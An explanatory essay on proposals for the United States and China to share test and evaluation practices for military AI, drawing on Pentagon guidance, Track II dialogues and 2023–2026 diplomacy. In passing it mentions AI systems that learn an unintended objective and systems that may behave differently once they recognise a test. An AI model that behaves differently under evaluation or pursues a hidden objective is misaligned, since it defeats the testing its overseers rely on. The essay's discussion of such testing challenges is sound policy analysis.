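# Should the United States and China share test and evaluation practices for military AI?

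## What military AI testing is, and the first proposals to share it

The United States and China are both building artificial intelligence (AI) into weapons, sensors and command systems, and both need to test whether these systems work. Since 2019, researchers at American think tanks, and later some Chinese experts, have proposed that the two militaries share their test practices, meaning the principles, procedures and criteria they use for testing. Each military would keep its test results secret, such as the measured accuracy of a particular missile seeker or the cases in which it failed. Supporters hope that weapons would malfunction less often and that fewer malfunctions would be mistaken for attacks. Opponents say that sharing would expose weaknesses, improve the rival's weapons, or rest on claims that nobody can check.

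"Testing" is the usual shorthand for what militaries call test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testers check whether a system meets its specification, does what its users need, and behaves acceptably where they will use it. Under the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), testers verify a learned model by showing that it performs its task reasonably well on data that the developers held back from training. They validate it by showing that this performance is also good enough for the real environment and for the way commanders intend to use the system.

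### Why learned software is harder to test

One of the Department of Defense's examples is a hypothetical chemical weapons alarm that samples the air at intervals and decides whether each sample contains an agent. In an old-fashioned version, a programmer writes a rule that sounds the alarm if the concentration of a certain compound exceeds a threshold. A tester can read the rule, try values on either side of the threshold, and be fairly sure how the alarm will respond to the values in between. The Department regards this kind of hand-written AI as "just software", with nothing new for testers.

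A learned version contains no such rule. Developers show the model many labelled air samples and correct its mistakes, and its internal parameters are adjusted until most of its answers are right. Models that interpret images can have hundreds of millions of these parameters, and a parameter generally has no plain meaning. The tester therefore can't tell what the alarm will do by reading its parameters and has to infer it from the alarm's behaviour.

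That behaviour depends on the training data and on which errors the developers chose to penalise. If they penalise missed attacks heavily, the model will learn to sound the alarm at almost anything, perhaps so often that soldiers can't use it, even though it meets a specification based on detecting attacks. So testers have to check the data as well as the software, including whether the labels are right, whether the samples cover the whole mission, and whether anyone has tampered with the data.

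The alarm may also fail in unfamiliar conditions, such as a port full of diesel fumes if every training sample came from a desert range. Testers traditionally measure a system at selected points (of temperature, humidity and so on) and interpolate between them, which assumes that its behaviour changes smoothly. This assumption mostly holds for aircraft, and engineers can use physics to predict where it doesn't, notably near the speed of sound. No comparable theory exists for most learned models. A tiny change in input can flip the output, and failures may be scattered among ordinary conditions as well as extreme ones. This makes it hard to define the system's operating envelope, the set of conditions in which testers have shown that it works. The Department therefore tells its testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, often by different methods.

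An enemy will look for inputs that make a military AI system fail. He might repeatedly release a harmless vapour that a chemical alarm mistakes for nerve gas, until the soldiers switch the alarm off. Testers try to find such failures first with adversarial testing, in which a search program uses the result of each trial to choose the next input, looking for failures that a fixed test plan would miss. This method requires a trustworthy simulation. For some models, mathematicians can also compute a bound on the worst possible error.

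Then the developers retrain the alarm on samples from the port. Retraining can shift parameters throughout the model, so a fix for diesel fumes may make the alarm perform worse in the desert. Testers therefore have to repeat the old tests after a change, including the worst cases. Some systems also keep learning while in use. For autonomous weapons, Pentagon policy also requires a review before formal development and another before fielding. The second review must include a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

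Even a thorough programme of this kind has gaps. The Department left most of the testing of generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to later editions of its guidebook, and described the discipline as still in its infancy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, describes an even harder failure to catch, in which a system learns an objective that differs from the intended one and the difference may not show until the system is in real use.

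The Department also cleared the guidebook for unlimited distribution, so any engineer in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, can read it. The United States therefore already shares its general test methods, without asking for anything in return.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system shows the harm an automated weapon can do when it misidentifies a target. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. In another case, a battery mistakenly tracked a US fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. In 2003, Patriot classified targets using rules that engineers had written, so the case concerns automation in general and not machine learning.

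The British aircraft was a Tornado, and both of its crew died. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars (FlightGlobal, 2004). The aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power, though it seemed to the crew to be working. Human operators fired the Patriot missile. The American investigation concluded that they had followed existing procedures and acted in what they saw as self-defence (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British inquiry put more weight on the procedures, and named the classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) classes the Patriot shootings as automation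 bias, the habit of trusting a machine's judgment where a human's would be better.

Better tests alone might not have saved the three airmen, because people in the programme evidently knew of the weakness already. From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US secretary of defense, studied the shootings. Its full report is classified, but Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes its finding that the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise". The Board was also puzzled that nobody had ever mustered the resolve for a robust fix. SpaceNews reported that the Board called Patriot's performance against missiles a "substantial success". A weapon can do well at its main task and still kill friendly forces in the worst case, which is the reason for measuring the two separately.

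The Tornado belonged to an ally, and both governments investigated. Their findings came out in the same week of May 2004, nearly fourteen months after the shootdown. If a Patriot battery had shot down a Chinese aircraft in a crisis, leaders in Beijing would have had to decide much sooner whether someone had ordered it.

### Confidence-building measures and the first two proposals

Rivals have dealt with that problem before through confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps, such as notifying each other or exchanging information, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. A standard example is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two navies agreed on rules about dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, ways to signal the presence of submarines and the movements of ships, and regular consultations.

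Horowitz judges that the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". The United States and China signed similar agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between them have continued. The comparison with testing is also imperfect, because a captain can see whether the other ship keeps its distance, while a foreign military can't watch what happens on a test range.

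Government officials discuss such measures in Track I talks. In Track II talks, unofficial experts can try out ideas without committing their governments, and they often brief those governments afterwards.

Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania made the first of the two founding proposals at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), they looked for measures that could be feasible and useful to both sides despite their rivalry. The article version of the brief, *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, starts with common definitions, followed by joint civilian research, for instance on standards for verifying and validating self-driving vehicles. Unofficial and semi-official dialogues would then take up concrete technical problems, such as how to verify and validate a system and how it copes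 with a change of context. Governments would support common testing methods, including for civilian systems whose failure could kill. The last step, which would come "ultimately," is to bring testing into security dialogues and talks between the two militaries.

Testing runs through most of the sequence, but military testing comes near the end. Imbrie and Kania accepted that collaboration could prevent accidents and miscalculation, but they were cautious because it could also help a competitor field AI-enabled weapons sooner and make them work better. They left it to later research to establish how much different countries care about reliability before they field a weapon. This matters because a military that would have waited until its weapon worked could use the help to field it sooner, while one that would have fielded it regardless would get a safer weapon.

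In January 2021, Horowitz and Paul Scharre addressed military testing directly in CNAS's *AI and International Stability*. They began with the temptation to cut testing short because thorough testing takes time. A military that can't see how carefully its rival tests may suspect the rival of hurrying and hurry too, which gives the rival grounds for the same suspicion. Both can end up fielding weapons that neither trusts, which they called a "race to the bottom" on safety. They expected the pressure to hurry to be worst just before and during wars, and suggested that competition may have sped up the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. They also thought similar commercial pressure had added to the risk of accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots.

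They put forward four ways to ease the pressure, as ideas to examine and not as recommendations:

- National security leaders could say publicly that testing matters. This costs little, and carries more weight when money for test institutions follows. If a government says one thing and does another, the statement misleads.
- Militaries could publish how their test process works without giving technical details of any system. There is a precedent in American policy on legal reviews of new weapons: the United States urges other countries to carry out such reviews but does not release its own.
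- Countries could agree on international standards for testing military AI, building on civilian ones. Nobody could enforce or verify them, but they would give willing states something to converge on. Experts in an unofficial dialogue later attempted a list of such practices, which CNAS (2024) summarised.
- Civilian scientists could work together on AI safety, much as American and Soviet scientists did on the Apollo–Soyuz space mission of 1975. Since knowledge about AI is general-purpose, some of it would probably find its way into weapons.

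### Three benefits, with different requirements

Advocates of sharing tend to treat three benefits as one: fewer accidents, less pressure to rush, and more believable claims that an incident was an accident. These benefits require different kinds of sharing, and the evidence for them differs.

An exchange can prevent accidents only if at least one side learns something new and uses it. General statements about the importance of testing won't achieve that. Sharing methods for finding worst cases might, but the same methods also make weapons more effective, and Horowitz and Scharre did not settle whether a rival's reliable weapons are more dangerous than its accident-prone ones. In his 2026 article, Horowitz, who had since spent two years as a Pentagon official responsible for emerging capabilities, stressed that "militaries want their systems to work". He argued that modern militaries already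 test strictly, and that in the United States the difficulty of validating AI is a key obstacle to adopting it. If he is right about China too, the PLA has its own reasons to test well, and American advice would prevent fewer accidents than its advocates hope. But Horowitz was writing mainly about nuclear forces, where caution is greatest. He thought the risk was highest when enthusiasm is strong enough to get an algorithm deployed despite serious reliability problems, which could easily happen with drones and targeting software.

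Easing the pressure to rush takes less technical detail but more trust. Each side only has to believe that the other is not skipping tests, and a description of the testing process, including its reviews and who can stop a programme, could be enough. But a military that planned to rush could publish the same description. Reassurance about the rival also would not help much in wartime, when commanders want a weapon early because their own troops are dying.

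The least direct benefit of sharing test practices is that it could make accident claims more credible. When an autonomous vehicle fires on foreign forces, the other side can't tell whether a leader ordered it, the machine followed its programming in a situation no one had foreseen, or it broke down. Horowitz points out how hard it is to signal that an event was an accident when software is involved. If a military's engineers had explained beforehand which kinds of failure they look for and how they investigate them, a later claim of malfunction could be easier to believe. But a military with a reputation for exhaustive testing may also find it harder to persuade anyone that its weapon simply failed. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a separate measure, an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, with rules of behaviour, advance information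 about deployments and a channel for questions. Horowitz still favoured one in 2026, though he expected it to work best in peacetime.

He also thought the easiest measures to agree on might be those that share technology or best practice to improve safety without improving capabilities. He wrote that how to do this with AI "remains unclear from a technical perspective".

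## What two unofficial dialogues proposed

Two groups of experts have considered what the American and Chinese militaries could usefully tell each other about testing AI. INHR, an organisation that convenes unofficial international talks, brought together a group that wrote 22 model practices for testing military AI. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing run a separate, broader dialogue on AI and national security. Its members have proposed exchanging test practices as one of several ways to prevent a crisis.

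### How the INHR talks went

The INHR dialogue began in 2018, according to INHR's *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), a notice for an event at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. The speakers at that event had all taken part in the dialogue, and included a retired associate professor from China's National Defense University, an Indian lieutenant general and a scholar from the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy. American, Chinese, Indian and European experts spent nearly two years on the testing work and finished it in December 2024. CNAS published a summary.

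Two American participants described the talks to Brandi Vincent before a meeting in Thailand in May 2024, for her DefenseScoop article *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The other, a former senior official, spoke anonymously. The article doesn't name the organisers, but it almost certainly concerns the INHR dialogue. The evidence is that CNAS lists Vincent (2024) among its press mentions, the participants traced their AI talks to about 2018, and they were about to finish test guidelines that, like the December text, had a part on investigating incidents. The article quotes no Chinese participant, so the episodes below come only from American accounts.

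In one role-play, an invented country's weapon hit another country's aircraft and killed the pilot. The weapon's owners had to show that they hadn't intended the killing and that the algorithm had gone wrong. The participants soon saw that, with relations as tense as those between Washington and Beijing, nobody would believe such a claim from either side. The anonymous official thought that a military could prove an accident only if it had already done immense work on safety standards and transparency. The official also said the exercise had persuaded the Chinese experts, who had preferred to discuss broad principles, that they would have to go into detail.

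The role-play is partial evidence that sharing test practices could make accident claims more credible. It showed that a bare claim of malfunction does not convince, but not whether earlier exchanges about testing would change that. To find out, the participants would have had to replay the scene with such exchanges in the background, and the official mentioned no second run.

A discussion of acceptable error rates went badly. A Chinese official suggested a "75% safety level", and the Americans asked whether he would accept a 25% risk of an accident. He replied by asking what the harm would be: "One dead American?" The American who told the story acknowledged that the official may have been joking.

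Even as a serious proposal, the number would have meant little without a definition of failure and a unit, such as per shot, per patrol or per year. A missile that misses a quarter of its targets may still be useful, but one that attacks the wrong target that often endangers its own side. Two militaries that exchanged safety figures without first agreeing on what they were counting could easily end up more alarmed than before.

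Shanahan had run into the same problem with terminology. When he joined, around 2020, the group was working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, probably the draft in the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*. The American and Chinese participants misunderstood each other until both sides wrote down their definitions. For example, a Chinese expert might say "platform" where an American said "system".

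### The 22 model practices

The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, has ten practices on design and development, five on deployment, and seven on standards, incidents and confidence-building.

Under the design practices, developers plan for testing from the start, use data from conditions as close as possible to real operations, and decide in advance how far simulation will replace field trials. If a weapon or critical decision-support system includes generative AI, testers must specify "negligible limits" for its errors and check that it stays within them. The deployment practices cover the whole system, including its links to older equipment. Red teams attack the assumptions behind the design, and testers take special care with systems that keep learning in the field, because these can drift into untested states.

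The last group of recommendations is for governments. They should draw on civilian standards, share lessons about testing, and consider whether any of the practices could become a binding agreement. Until they have more experience with military AI, they should be cautious with systems whose effects are unknown or disputed.

American testers would find much of this familiar from the Pentagon's own guidance. The experts set no numerical thresholds. CNAS described their aim as finding out whether the delegations could agree on principles and practices at all. They could, but agreement at this level leaves many decisions to each military, as four of the practices show.

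**Retesting before redeployment.** The experts proposed that a military test a system before and after first deploying it, and again before each move to a different operating environment, until it retires the system. It should also look for new hazards before a move and specify who may update a model in the field, including the role of tactical units. This would catch a chemical alarm that works in the desert but fails in a port full of diesel fumes. But the experts did not define a "different" environment, so it is unclear whether a drone that passed its tests in the Taiwan Strait in summer would need retesting there in winter. Each military would decide for itself, and would be most tempted to skip retesting in a crisis, when it was moving units quickly. The later tests may also be narrower than the original ones. An exchange could still be useful, because a military can explain how it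 decides when to retest without naming any system.

**Testing whether operators can supervise the system.** Testers should measure how well human operators can supervise a system under operational conditions. The experts wanted the whole decision cycle to be under "complete control", with commanders and operators responsible for targeting. The Patriot shootings showed that having a human press the button isn't enough. A tester could, for example, give operators a mixture of right and wrong target classifications at the speed of combat and count how many of the wrong ones they reject. The experts didn't prescribe a trial like this or set a pass mark, so two militaries could both report that they test supervision and mean very different things by it.

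**Standards for investigating serious incidents.** Governments should consider setting standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" during exercises or operations. The experts listed what these standards might cover:

- which incidents are serious enough to investigate, and whether the investigation should stay within the country;
- how investigators get access to classified information, and what they may publish;
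- how the military fixes the fault;
- how much it tells others about the incident and the repair.

The participants did not write the standards themselves. The anonymous official told DefenseScoop that this part of the guidelines could be practical and help make weapons safer, but did not expect either country to let the other lead an inquiry. China, the official said, probably wouldn't admit the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. A rival would therefore need reasons to believe that the other side's investigators will find the cause and that the weapon will stay out of service until it is fixed. A military could publish rules on both points in peacetime. Given how long the inquiries into the Tornado shootdown took, the rules would probably do little in the first hours after a shooting, but they could do more to reassure a rival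 that the same weapon won't fail again the following week.

**Publishing parts of the test process.** The experts use firmer wording here, saying that states "should publicly release" aspects of how they test, though they may withhold specific documents for national security reasons. Candidates for release include documentation standards, design policy and doctrine, legal review procedures, and the criteria for deciding how rigorously to test safety-critical components and how severe a potential accident would be. These are all test practices, not results. The United States could comply with little change, since the Pentagon has already published its guidebook.

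### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and its glossaries

Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began their dialogue in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The teams met in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* says the teams worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly.

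The experts agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight, and that humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping endorsed the nuclear principle in November 2024, and a speaker at an event held by Brookings (2025) recalled this with pride. The experts had agreed on the principle before the presidents endorsed it, but that doesn't prove that the presidents got the idea from them.

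The participants also discovered how often they used the same word for different things. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Each team set out what its own government's agencies had published, and they compared the results rather than seek a compromise definition. Each team then produced its own glossary. Brookings (2024) first published the American glossary, which has no official standing, in August 2024. It gained nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026.

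The American glossary has no entry for testing, verification or validation, but several of its definitions include testing. "Meaningful human control", for instance, requires a weapon that its makers have designed and tested for effective control, as well as trained operators with enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful. The American team also noted that no method yet exists for measuring how much users trust an AI system, which complicates testing operators for automation bias. If the two militaries ever exchange test documents, they will first need to settle what each means by a "validated" system.

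### The exchange of November 2025

In November 2025, four members of the dialogue published an exchange about crises that start with military AI. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, divided such a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis starts with a technical failure or with a government's use of an AI-enabled system. The other country sees what the system does and suffers the effects, such as deaths or damaged infrastructure. It then responds, perhaps with AI-enabled systems of its own, which can fail in turn and make the crisis worse.

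Sisson listed three kinds of technical failure: an error in the model that engineers can identify, an error that they can't, and a signal distorted by natural causes. She also listed four ways governments might start a crisis by using AI. They could disrupt something or destroy it, and do either deliberately or through an accidental or unauthorised act. Better testing would mainly reduce the technical failures, especially the identifiable errors, and would do almost nothing about deliberate attacks. Sisson could not say how common any of these causes would be, because there is no accepted way to estimate their probabilities. She suggested counting the foreseeable scenarios or starting with the systems closest to deployment instead, but considered both approaches imperfect.

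Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, proposed eight measures in reply. One was to exchange TEVV principles and "documenting processes (not code)" for AI in intelligence and surveillance, command and control, and weapons systems. He also suggested that the two countries adopt a shared classification of failures and incidents, notify each other of exercises that involve AI, and report the safety lessons afterward. He presented these as possible "no-regrets" steps but accepted that transparency can create security vulnerabilities.

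"Not code" rules out something that neither military was likely to share anyway. It leaves open whether to share the material between general principles and code, which includes test data, failure cases, pass marks and the conditions in which a system has worked. For a system that learned its behaviour from data, some of this can reveal more than the code. Kahl's emphasis on principles and processes suggests that he would keep most of it secret too, but the proposal is a single line in a list of eight and doesn't specify which parts he would share.

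Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, wanted more detail on failures. He proposed a log, sorted by type and impact, of errors that engineers can understand, such as bad data or a disconnected sensor. For errors they can't explain, he proposed regular assessment reports on cases in which a system behaved very differently than expected, such as a drone misidentifying its target. Over time, these records could help distinguish the limits of a model from the effects of outside events. Sun did not propose that the two militaries exchange the records, which would mean sharing test results, much more than Kahl suggested. But a military could keep such records in peacetime and show a relevant extract after an accident, though it would have to convince its rival that the extract was genuine.

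Sun also shared the worry behind the INHR practice on supervision. He wrote that in many systems nominally under human control, the human only gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene.

Xiao Qian, the fourth contributor and deputy director of CISS, proposed that both countries mark out areas too sensitive for cooperation, stop enlarging them, and work together in "low-sensitivity areas, such as AI safety principles, best practices, and capacity-building" (Xiao, 2025). Best practices for testing a civilian chatbot would presumably qualify, but Xiao did not say whether those for testing a missile would. The case for sharing military test practices depends on whether they do.

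### What the members proposed in 2026

The clearest Chinese support for the idea came in June 2026, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. Qi Haotian of Peking University recommended hotlines first, and then "perhaps even, in the future, limited and localized sharing of testing and validation practices". He hoped this would reduce the risk of serious misjudgment. In the same collection, Sun, who also favours dialogue, was more reserved. He advised the two countries to build on principles they already shared "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation", and saw much more room for cooperation outside the military.

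Qi was more specific about what to do once something has gone wrong. He wanted a channel for checking whether an AI anomaly is real or faked, and whether it is local or spreading, without immediately assigning blame. Each side would report a few facts, such as the time window, the sector affected, how confident it was about who was responsible, and what it had done to contain the problem. These facts are easier to give than test documents, but a government would have to gather them within minutes or hours.

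In September 2026, Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University published *Advancing human control of military AI* with Brookings. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Jiang wanted explicit red lines around nuclear weapons, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He warned that without a shared definition, the two countries could use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. His request shows that this central term still had no agreed meaning two years after the glossaries first appeared.

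A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. In her view, nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has chosen a response, which can take days. Test practices that the militaries had exchanged in advance would still be available during such a delay.

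At a Brookings event in October 2026, experts again discussed testing, but mostly of advanced AI in general. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) doesn't identify the speakers as members of the Tsinghua dialogue. Kyle Chan of Brookings recommended "selective sharing", starting with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought technical exchanges could improve safety without binding limits, and gave the example of testing systems that may behave differently once they recognise a test. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now, partly because the data for such negotiations don't exist. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic; these would readily include test practices.

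### How the two dialogues compare

The INHR group covered testing in much more detail than Kahl did. Its practices would give two militaries enough to discuss over several meetings, while his proposal would be one agenda item. But Kahl described the exchange itself more precisely, naming the two parties, the kinds of system and one thing to leave out. The INHR practices are for all governments, and most of them describe how a military should test, whether or not it tells anyone. A workable proposal would probably need both Kahl's bilateral exchange and some of the INHR practices for the two militaries to discuss.

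Chinese officials may find it easier to accept a text from the INHR group, which Indian and European experts also helped to write, than an American one. But a group that has to suit so many countries is unlikely to settle details that matter mainly between the United States and China, such as what happens after a drone collision in the South China Sea. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams can take up such cases directly, and they have known each other for years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, an American participant, described their progress as "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. His colleague David Edelman said that the dialogue rested on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Xiao, by contrast, had called rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". If Xiao is right, sharing test practices will have to wait for better relations, whereas on Edelman's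 view it could start now if each side benefits.

Both groups can reach officials. The Americans in the INHR talks met Pentagon policy and technology staff before the Thailand meeting and planned to meet them again afterwards. Kahl used to run the Pentagon's policy office. CISS does commissioned research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign affairs, science and finance ministries, and in June 2026 a CISS delegation met China's disarmament ambassador in Geneva. Links to the PLA are harder to find. The CISS report does not list the defence ministry among its clients, and a retired teacher from a military university can't commit the armed forces to anything. Edelman counts the governments' "total deniability" among the advantages of such talks, but that deniability also makes it hard to tell whether anyone in either military has taken up the ideas.

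There is no public evidence that either military has adopted a practice because of these dialogues. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook overlaps with the INHR text, for instance on repeating tests after a change, but American testers had their own reasons for repeating them. Neither government had publicly endorsed the September 2026 proposals when they were reported. Qi believes that unofficial talks have had "tangible policy impact", but he said the next step was to overcome bureaucratic barriers and bring the talks' findings into military decisions.

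## What the two governments have said and agreed

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. They had also promised each other a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. As far as is publicly known, they had not exchanged test practices for military AI, and neither had offered to.

### American policy

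The main American statement is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department launched it in February 2023, revised it that November and invited other governments to endorse it. It isn't legally binding, but governments that endorse it agree to test military AI rigorously, for well-defined uses and throughout each system's life. If a system keeps learning in service, they should make sure, for instance by monitoring it, that its critical safety features have not degraded. They should also be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

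The Declaration has much less on openness between countries. Developers are to document their methods, data sources and design procedures so that their own military's personnel can audit them, but foreigners get no access. Endorsing governments also promise to publicise their commitment and to keep discussing with one another how to carry it out. A government could do all this without telling a rival how it tests. More than 50 governments support the Declaration but China declined to sign it, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), so China would not be in those discussions.

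President Donald Trump's administration did little with the Declaration in its first year. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 dealt mostly with the private sector and largely avoided norms for military AI, as three CNAS researchers complained in Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*. The three, including Paul Scharre, who had co-written the 2021 proposals, wanted the State Department to build on the Declaration by sharing information about how to make AI-enabled weapons perform as designed. But they listed "best practices on test and evaluation" among the topics to work on with allies, and put human control of nuclear weapons first among those to work on with China.

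The administration's record on testing is mixed. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to cut its staff by about half. The cuts are public, and a PLA analyst may find them more informative than the Pentagon's guidebook. In June 2026, the administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, noted that both documents promote the evaluation of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and treat military applications as one source of risk.

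### What the law lets American officers tell the PLA

Section 1201 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000 bars the secretary of defense from authorizing any exchange with the PLA that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of twelve subjects. These include nuclear operations, surveillance and reconnaissance, joint warfighting experiments, military-related technology transfers, classified or restricted information, and a catch-all for other advanced capabilities. Search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations are exempt.

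Military AI plainly falls within several of these subjects, but Congress banned only exposure that is inappropriate and creates a risk, and in practice the secretary judges whether it does. An American officer could explain the published guidebook without exposing anything new, but describing how often a particular drone had misidentified ships in trials would almost certainly expose new information. Between these cases the secretary has some discretion, though he would have to defend his choice to a Congress suspicious of China.

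US export rules limit the technical detail that can be shared with China. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations restrict the transfer of "technical data", which includes information required to design, produce, operate, test or modify a weapon. The State Department's policy is to refuse licences for China. The definition excludes general engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, general descriptions of a system, and information in the public domain, including documents that the responsible agency has cleared for unlimited release.

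The regulations therefore permit roughly the kind of exchange that Colin Kahl proposed, covering principles and documenting processes. However, they can restrict some practices as well as results. A detailed procedure for testing one model of missile can count as technical data even if it contains no measurements. An American delegation would be safest bringing only documents that the Pentagon has already made public. The PLA would then learn little that it couldn't already have read, apart from the answers to its questions, and most of the new information would have to come from the Chinese side.

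### Chinese policy

In a December 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could cause "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). It urged countries to make AI safer, more reliable and more controllable, to ensure that humans can halt a weapon at any time, and to avoid using immature technology that could do serious harm. A military can hardly know whether a technology is immature without testing it, but China did not propose testing standards or suggest that militaries describe their tests to each other. In its November 2025 arms control white paper, China said the United Nations should play the central role in governing new fields such as AI.

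Chinese officials came a little closer to discussing openness in February 2026, at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation. According to the ministry's account, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, he called for weapons to remain under human control and for countries to manage military AI in tiers and categories. He also said China would avoid an AI arms race and "maintain policy transparency", but the account contains nothing about testing.

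"Policy transparency" usually means explaining a country's intentions, such as whether it would use nuclear weapons first. It could also cover testing policy, such as the PLA's criteria for when to retest a weapon, but no Chinese official has publicly interpreted the phrase this way. In addition, the foreign ministry speaks for China at such meetings, while the PLA would have to supply the testing documents.

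Of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit, 35 signed the closing declaration, but the United States and China did not. The United States had endorsed the texts of the two earlier REAIM summits, in 2023 and 2024. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, attributed the American refusal to a wish to keep a technological lead, and China's to vague wording and the fear of a Western-dominated order. His account of American motives reads like official Chinese criticism. The two obstacles he thought the countries shared are more useful: military AI is so secret that rules for it would be hard to verify or enforce, and general principles don't deal with concrete problems such as battlefield misjudgment. A technical exchange on testing would address the second obstacle, but it would have to go into detail, which would make the secrecy problem worse.

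### The talks of 2023 and 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 and agreed to start government talks on AI. They also agreed to resume high-level contacts between the two militaries, which China had broken off in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

American and Chinese officials held their first AI meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It produced no decisions and no joint statement, as both governments had led observers to expect. China-US Focus reported that the Chinese delegation wanted the United States to relax its limits on technology exports, and proposed joint research and development instead. American officials had described the talks as a way of managing competition responsibly. The article suggested that later rounds might include the defence departments, which implies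 that the military had little part in this one. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, wrote that the meeting stalled, and recommended that each country pair its senior officials with technical experts next time. They favoured a modest exchange of technical best practices, including on failures of reliability, without negotiating over export controls. That would suit test engineers, but Chinese officials had made export controls one of their main subjects.

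Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed on the need to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner. This was the first time the two presidents had jointly addressed military AI. The commitment to human control covers who makes the decision, but not whether the AI systems informing it are reliable, which is what testing assesses. A president could control the decision and still act on a false warning if an AI-enabled early-warning system mistook a satellite launch for a missile attack.

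The two governments held no further official AI talks for nearly two years. Biden left office in January 2025, and by early September 2026 Xiao found it "remarkable" that the world's two leading AI powers had gone so long without an official conversation about the technology. The unofficial dialogues continued and kept several of the ideas for an agenda under discussion.

### The September 2026 agreement

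Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the decision on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not yet formally announced it, although Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Xiao observed in September that China had still not published an agenda or objectives, which left the United States to propose many of the topics.

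The two countries' trade negotiators held the first talks in New York around 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. The Americans proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent wanted the two powers to move "from opaque to more transparency".

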